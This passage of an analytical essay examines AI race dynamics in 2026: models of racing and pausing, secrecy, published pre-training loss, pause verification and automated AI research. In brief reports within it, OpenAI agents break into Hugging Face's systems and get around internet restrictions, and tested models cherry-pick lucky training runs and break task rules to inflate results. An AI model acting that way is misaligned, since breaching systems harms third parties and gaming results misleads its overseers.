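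With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at g = 0.9 instead, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms facing a hazard of 0.3 would then pace, whereas at g = 0.5 they would race. Faster safety research helps because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* then adds a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. Two firms that are pacing can deter each other from speeding up by threatening to race in response. But a firm that cheats can now race for the whole delay before its rival finds out. Both firms then run at full speed, so the cheater keeps its lead. A longer delay gives the cheater a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

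The table applies the paper's formula to a constant hazard, using the same α, β and g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The model has no fixed unit of time, so the last column assumes that profits triple in a year when both firms race, which is roughly how fast OpenAI's revenue has grown.

| Hazard | Longest delay that allows pacing | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 1 |
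| 0.75 | 0.27 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 7 |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

The months are only a rough illustration, because a discount rate of 3 makes the firms extremely impatient. At a rate of 1.2, the limit for a hazard of 0.75 rises from three months to about nine. At either rate, secrecy matters only when the danger is moderate, because firms race when the danger is low even if they can see everything, and hold back when it is high enough even if they can see very little.

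Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example by letting in outside evaluators. They assume that an internal model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. But laboratories already use unreleased models in their own work, so a hidden lead could benefit a firm sooner than their analysis assumes.

### Whether it is safer to know

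*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an older and better-known model in which danger instead rises as developers learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. According to Bova and colleagues, the paper compares cases in which developers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. In this model, the developer with the best mix of capability and speed is certain to win, and each developer chooses only once how much safety to give up.

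Suppose two developers have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, and enmity, or how much they mind losing, is 1. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. It rises to 42 percent if both capabilities are public, because developers who find out that they are almost level cut safety to almost nothing.

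The order is less fixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is still zero when neither developer knows any capability, including its own. It is 56 percent when each knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both capabilities are public. Some public knowledge can reduce the danger even here, because a developer that is clearly ahead learns that it can be careful and still win.

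Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. If two states have performance k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the better state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the certainty that Armstrong and his co-authors assume.

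In this model, public information makes states compete less when they find they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless m is high, so making capabilities public is usually safer than leaving each state to know only its own. For AI, the safer choice depends on whether a lead of a few months is decisive. The frequent changes at the top of the capability rankings suggest that no such lead has been decisive so far, though people who expect superintelligence think a later one might be.

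Most of the remaining disagreement comes from what developers can do with the information. In the two models of safety choices, developers learn how close they are and then decide once, so the information can only make them more or less desperate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they can see whether a rival has sped up and then respond, which makes it possible to punish cheating.

Even when developers can respond, seeing more does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop racing but cannot restart, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If news travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be reckless and will never stop. When this suspicion is moderate, faster news can at first do harm, because each firm would rather wait to see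 the other stop than stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when news travels faster still.

| Model | What developers learn | Can they respond? | Effect of more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Capabilities | No | More danger than with no knowledge at all |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capabilities | No | Public is safer than private, unless small leads decide the race |
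| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | A rival's progress | Yes, repeatedly | Safer when the danger is moderate |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether a rival has stopped | Yes, but only by stopping | Usually safer, but can do harm when trust is moderate |

Real laboratories can change course every few weeks, so they are closer to the models in which developers respond to one another. But in those models, openness helps mainly by protecting an existing slowdown. If nobody has slowed down, openness lacks that benefit, and news that a rival has a powerful new method may make everyone hurry, as the breakthrough view predicts.

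### Publishing the loss

OpenAI tried a limited form of openness on 22 November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included pre-training loss figures that laboratories normally keep to themselves. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent and a loss of 0.76 to 47 percent.

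On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce important results in mathematics. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

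The figures revealed an acceleration that outsiders could not have measured. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. If a particular new method was responsible, its effect on loss stayed hidden for about nine months, although customers could see that the models were improving.

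The acceleration may not be as large as it looks. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and that others worry about a change in how its models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz thinks the improvement is probably real. He also points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

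Reasoning training, the clearest recent example of an important new method, arrived in those years, and loss would not have shown it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply dated 4 December, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss is not enough for setting limits. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

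| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan had two other objections, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A developer could avoid the limit with almost no downside by changing its training so that the measured loss got worse but the model did not. A limit could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

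Pachocki had already conceded that loss does not capture reasoning and that developers use different test data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Both companies also report their own figures. Publishing these figures could let rivals learn about internal models sooner, but only if the companies keep publishing them and outsiders can verify them.

OpenAI acknowledged that competitors can tell from the figures where it stands. Anthropic responded publicly by publishing its own figures within two weeks. Nobody outside the company can see whether it also reacted by moving chips into pre-training.

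### How long a pause can last

If two countries agreed to pause AI development, each would want to know that the other had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring this would take and finds that the amount rises the longer the pause lasts.

In the main example, one country is six months ahead. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap narrows and has to rely on its own slower research. Data centres keep growing during a pause, so a follower that keeps its promise for a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months, and one that keeps it for two years needs only 5.7. In each case, the catch-up time is how long the leader has to find out and restart.

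Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 1.0 for an open race. A country that is caught ends up in the open race. A 32 percent chance of getting caught in time is therefore just enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high, and at some point the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth.

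In the example, the agreement can last 18.9 months, until the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it can last 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it cannot begin. At the original inspection cost, it can last 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it. The agreement is harder to sustain when the countries are more alike. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and need about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

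Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, so the dates are illustrative. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is worth having in itself. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader but still loses the race to the most advanced AI, because the leader restarts after 36 months. At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

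In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks as compute grows, and a secret new method would shorten it further. If the follower makes the change described earlier during a pause and gets six times the effective research compute, its catch-up time falls at once from 12 months to about 7.2 in the simpler version of the model, where research speed stays constant. That is just above the point at which the agreement fails. Inspectors who only counted chips would not notice the change. The pause that Gan tests also requires developers to train models only in audited clusters and to open their research to the other side, which would give inspectors some chance of finding the method.

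## Automated AI research as a possible trigger

A laboratory can also make faster progress without new chips by using its AI models to do part of the research. Unlike earlier innovations, automated research speeds up the search for the next method, which may speed up the search again. Rivals matched reasoning training within months, so no developer kept a long lead. With automated research, a lead of a few months might grow before rivals could copy the method. In the extreme case, an AI system would design and develop its successor without human help.

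### When the loop sustains itself

Economists have begun to model this loop. In July 2026, METR published a post by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a new paper on AI's contribution to AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration on its own.

A simple calculation, the author's own, shows when automated AI research would keep accelerating. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. Each time better methods double algorithmic efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling takes more research than the last. The doublings come faster and faster if each takes less than twice as much research as the one before, but they slow down if each takes more than twice as much, even though AI still does all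 the work.

In the table, the first doubling takes six months, and a rival follows the same path four months later. The last three columns show how many times more efficient the leader's methods are than the rival's at that moment.

| Research each doubling needs, compared with the one before | Months for the first three doublings | Gap after 1 doubling | After 5 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
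| 1.6 times | 6, 4.8, 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| 2 times | 6, 6, 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.4 times | 6, 7.2, 8.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The rival is four months behind in every row, but that lag comes to matter much more in the top row. The trend in that row can't continue forever, because it would require infinitely many doublings within 30 months.

A shortage of chips for experiments is the most likely thing to stop the loop. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of chips. Suppose that with a fixed stock of chips, twice as many AI researchers produce only 1.41 times as much research. For the loop to speed up, each doubling of efficiency must then need less than 1.41 times as much research as the one before. In the top row it needs 1.6 times as much, so each doubling would take 13 percent longer than the last and the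 loop would fade. If researchers cannot substitute for experiments at all, the extra researchers would just wait for chips.

Better methods can also reduce the compute that experiments need, but an idea that helps only at large scale, as the transformer did, may need a large experiment to test it. Real laboratories also keep adding chips, so a weakening feedback loop could look self-sustaining for years.

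Choosing experiments well would loosen the limit. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight research problems. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate AI agent writes the code for every model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute, a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37). In Gan's equation, 2.3 times as much research compute would make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

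Sherburn found that this multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores on the same problems show no similar acceleration. The experiments are also tiny by frontier laboratory standards, and a model that chooses small experiments well may not be as good at choosing large ones.

### How much of the research AI does

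In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. If the part Claude led had taken no time and the rest had gone no faster, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast. The 26 percent figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding, also from September, that its research pace had not shown a sustained doubling.

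Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation possible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company measured a rise in its agents' success rate between March and October, from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor a training run but only 35 percent of attempts to launch one.

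OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. By Gan's equation, losing that much research compute would cut the pace by 16 percent, so the researchers valued the agents at roughly a 20 percent gain in speed. This estimate crudely converts a hypothetical answer, but it suggests a much smaller effect than some other surveys do.

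Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic models, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. His result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, the laboratory's research won't go twice as fast if researchers have to wait for compute.

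### Whole projects

Figures for separate tasks are weak evidence of whether AI can carry a research project from the first idea to a working method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test of this called InnovationEval, and their early answer is that it cannot. They gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of training language models. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the technique, but neither model had seen it.

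Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluding gains that broke the task's rules. Sol also seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, which made their methods look better than they were. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory would have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

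Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training and still did not match it, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of. But the test covered only one technique, and both original models were older than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October.

The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team based at Princeton, reports a similar result from two case studies. The team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars in credits and compute, and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had suggested directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data, and they finished with more than half of their credits unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

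These tests ask whether AI can replace a researcher, but a laboratory can speed up a great deal while AI only assists.

### The report that Anthropic's pace had doubled

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Their source was a report METR published on 5 November, after its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

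The clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration, which METR considered very uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

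The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones AI research improves most. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR thought it might have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because the sample was small.

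METR's conclusion conflicts less with Anthropic's September finding than it seems. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5, also from September, and later about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace with one jump, at Claude Mythos. Rivals could see only the public models, so until METR described the whole acceleration, they could not have responded to all of it except through rumour.

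Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company did so because the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

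Good AI assistants could double the pace once and then add little more. After a year, this would look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration, so the doubling does not show that the loop sustains itself. METR saw no major bottleneck in compute, data or methods that would stop progress within 12 months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

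### Racing and restraint in 2026

Developers called for a slower pace in the same months in which their research was speeding up. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jakub Pachocki wrote in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.)

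On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not. On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on the speed of development. OpenAI had paused more training in September after another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, and it resumed frontier training on 1 October.

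Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models in November, apparently within ten days of one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, lists OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon among the recent releases. Without a memo or a changed release date, this timing is weak evidence that the companies were reacting to one another, because frequent releases sometimes coincide by chance. If each company released a flagship every two months on its own schedule, all three releases would fall within ten days of one another roughly once every two years.

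The timing test is hard to apply because automated research has no launch date, and no single event in this record divides a slower period from a faster one. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, before OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. But OpenAI also moved people into safety and alignment. Documented work in those areas rose by 77 percent from January to September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face incident.

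Anthropic's capability scores rose well above their earlier trend, while its training compute did not rise well above its own. This supports the view that the method mattered. But as with reasoning training, better tools would have raised the scores even if nobody had tried harder.

Some people inside the companies describe them as reacting to each other. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him but said he believed the company was trying its best. McCandlish's reason for the redactions was that he expected rivals to go faster if they learned what had sped up Anthropic. None of them named a decision that one company had made because of the other's automated research.

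The companies also showed real restraint. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of this than any public call to slow down, because halting a training run loses a company time against its competitors. But OpenAI stopped because of its own accidents, and the pauses covered only part of its work. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had meanwhile tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. In 2026 the companies held back particular training runs that had become dangerous but kept competing in research and releases.

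### Whether self-interest can favour a pause

The usual argument against a moratorium is that a rival will not stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had made a similar argument after an October 2025 public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced in September 2025 a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

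*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that racing is always in a country's interest. In its model, which had not yet been peer-reviewed, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and uncontrolled superintelligence means a loss of C for both states, where C can be greater than 1. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. W, between 0 and 1, measures how much better it is to win than to lose. The result also depends on how far apart the states are and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible.

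A simplified version, with the author's own assumptions, shows where the thresholds come from. Two equal states each have an even chance of winning if both pause or both race. A state that races alone always wins. Each racer adds an independent 15 percent risk, for a total of about 28 percent if both race. W is 1, so losing is worth nothing.

If both states pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause expects 0.85 − 0.15C, so it prefers to keep pausing if C is above 2.33. If the rival is already racing, joining gives a state a chance of winning but raises the danger for everyone, and pausing is better for it if C is above 2.83. Both states race if C is below the first threshold, and each pauses regardless of the other if C is above the second. Between the two thresholds, each does what it expects the other to do. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 1.3 and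 1.7.

The claim that a rival will not stop is therefore decisive only in some conditions. It matters most between the thresholds, where trust could support a pause and suspicion could lead to a race, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The upper threshold also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds to the danger. If the risk were 15 percent whether one state raced or both, a state whose rival was racing would gain nothing by pausing, however bad the catastrophe.

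Roussel and colleagues also find a case where the objection is correct. A leader that fears catastrophe may pause because it expects to win anyway, while a laggard that fears it less takes the opportunity to race. A pause would then also need some way to change the laggard's choice, such as a credible threat to resume.

In the same model, states race more readily when they are sure superintelligence is possible. A breakthrough in automated research could therefore start a race by removing doubt, even if it didn't change the gap between the states. It could also make a loss of control seem more likely or more harmful, which would favour a pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing expert statements and opinion polls. In their model, however, the outcome depends on what governments believe. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else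 matters", which amounts to setting W at its maximum and leaving out C.
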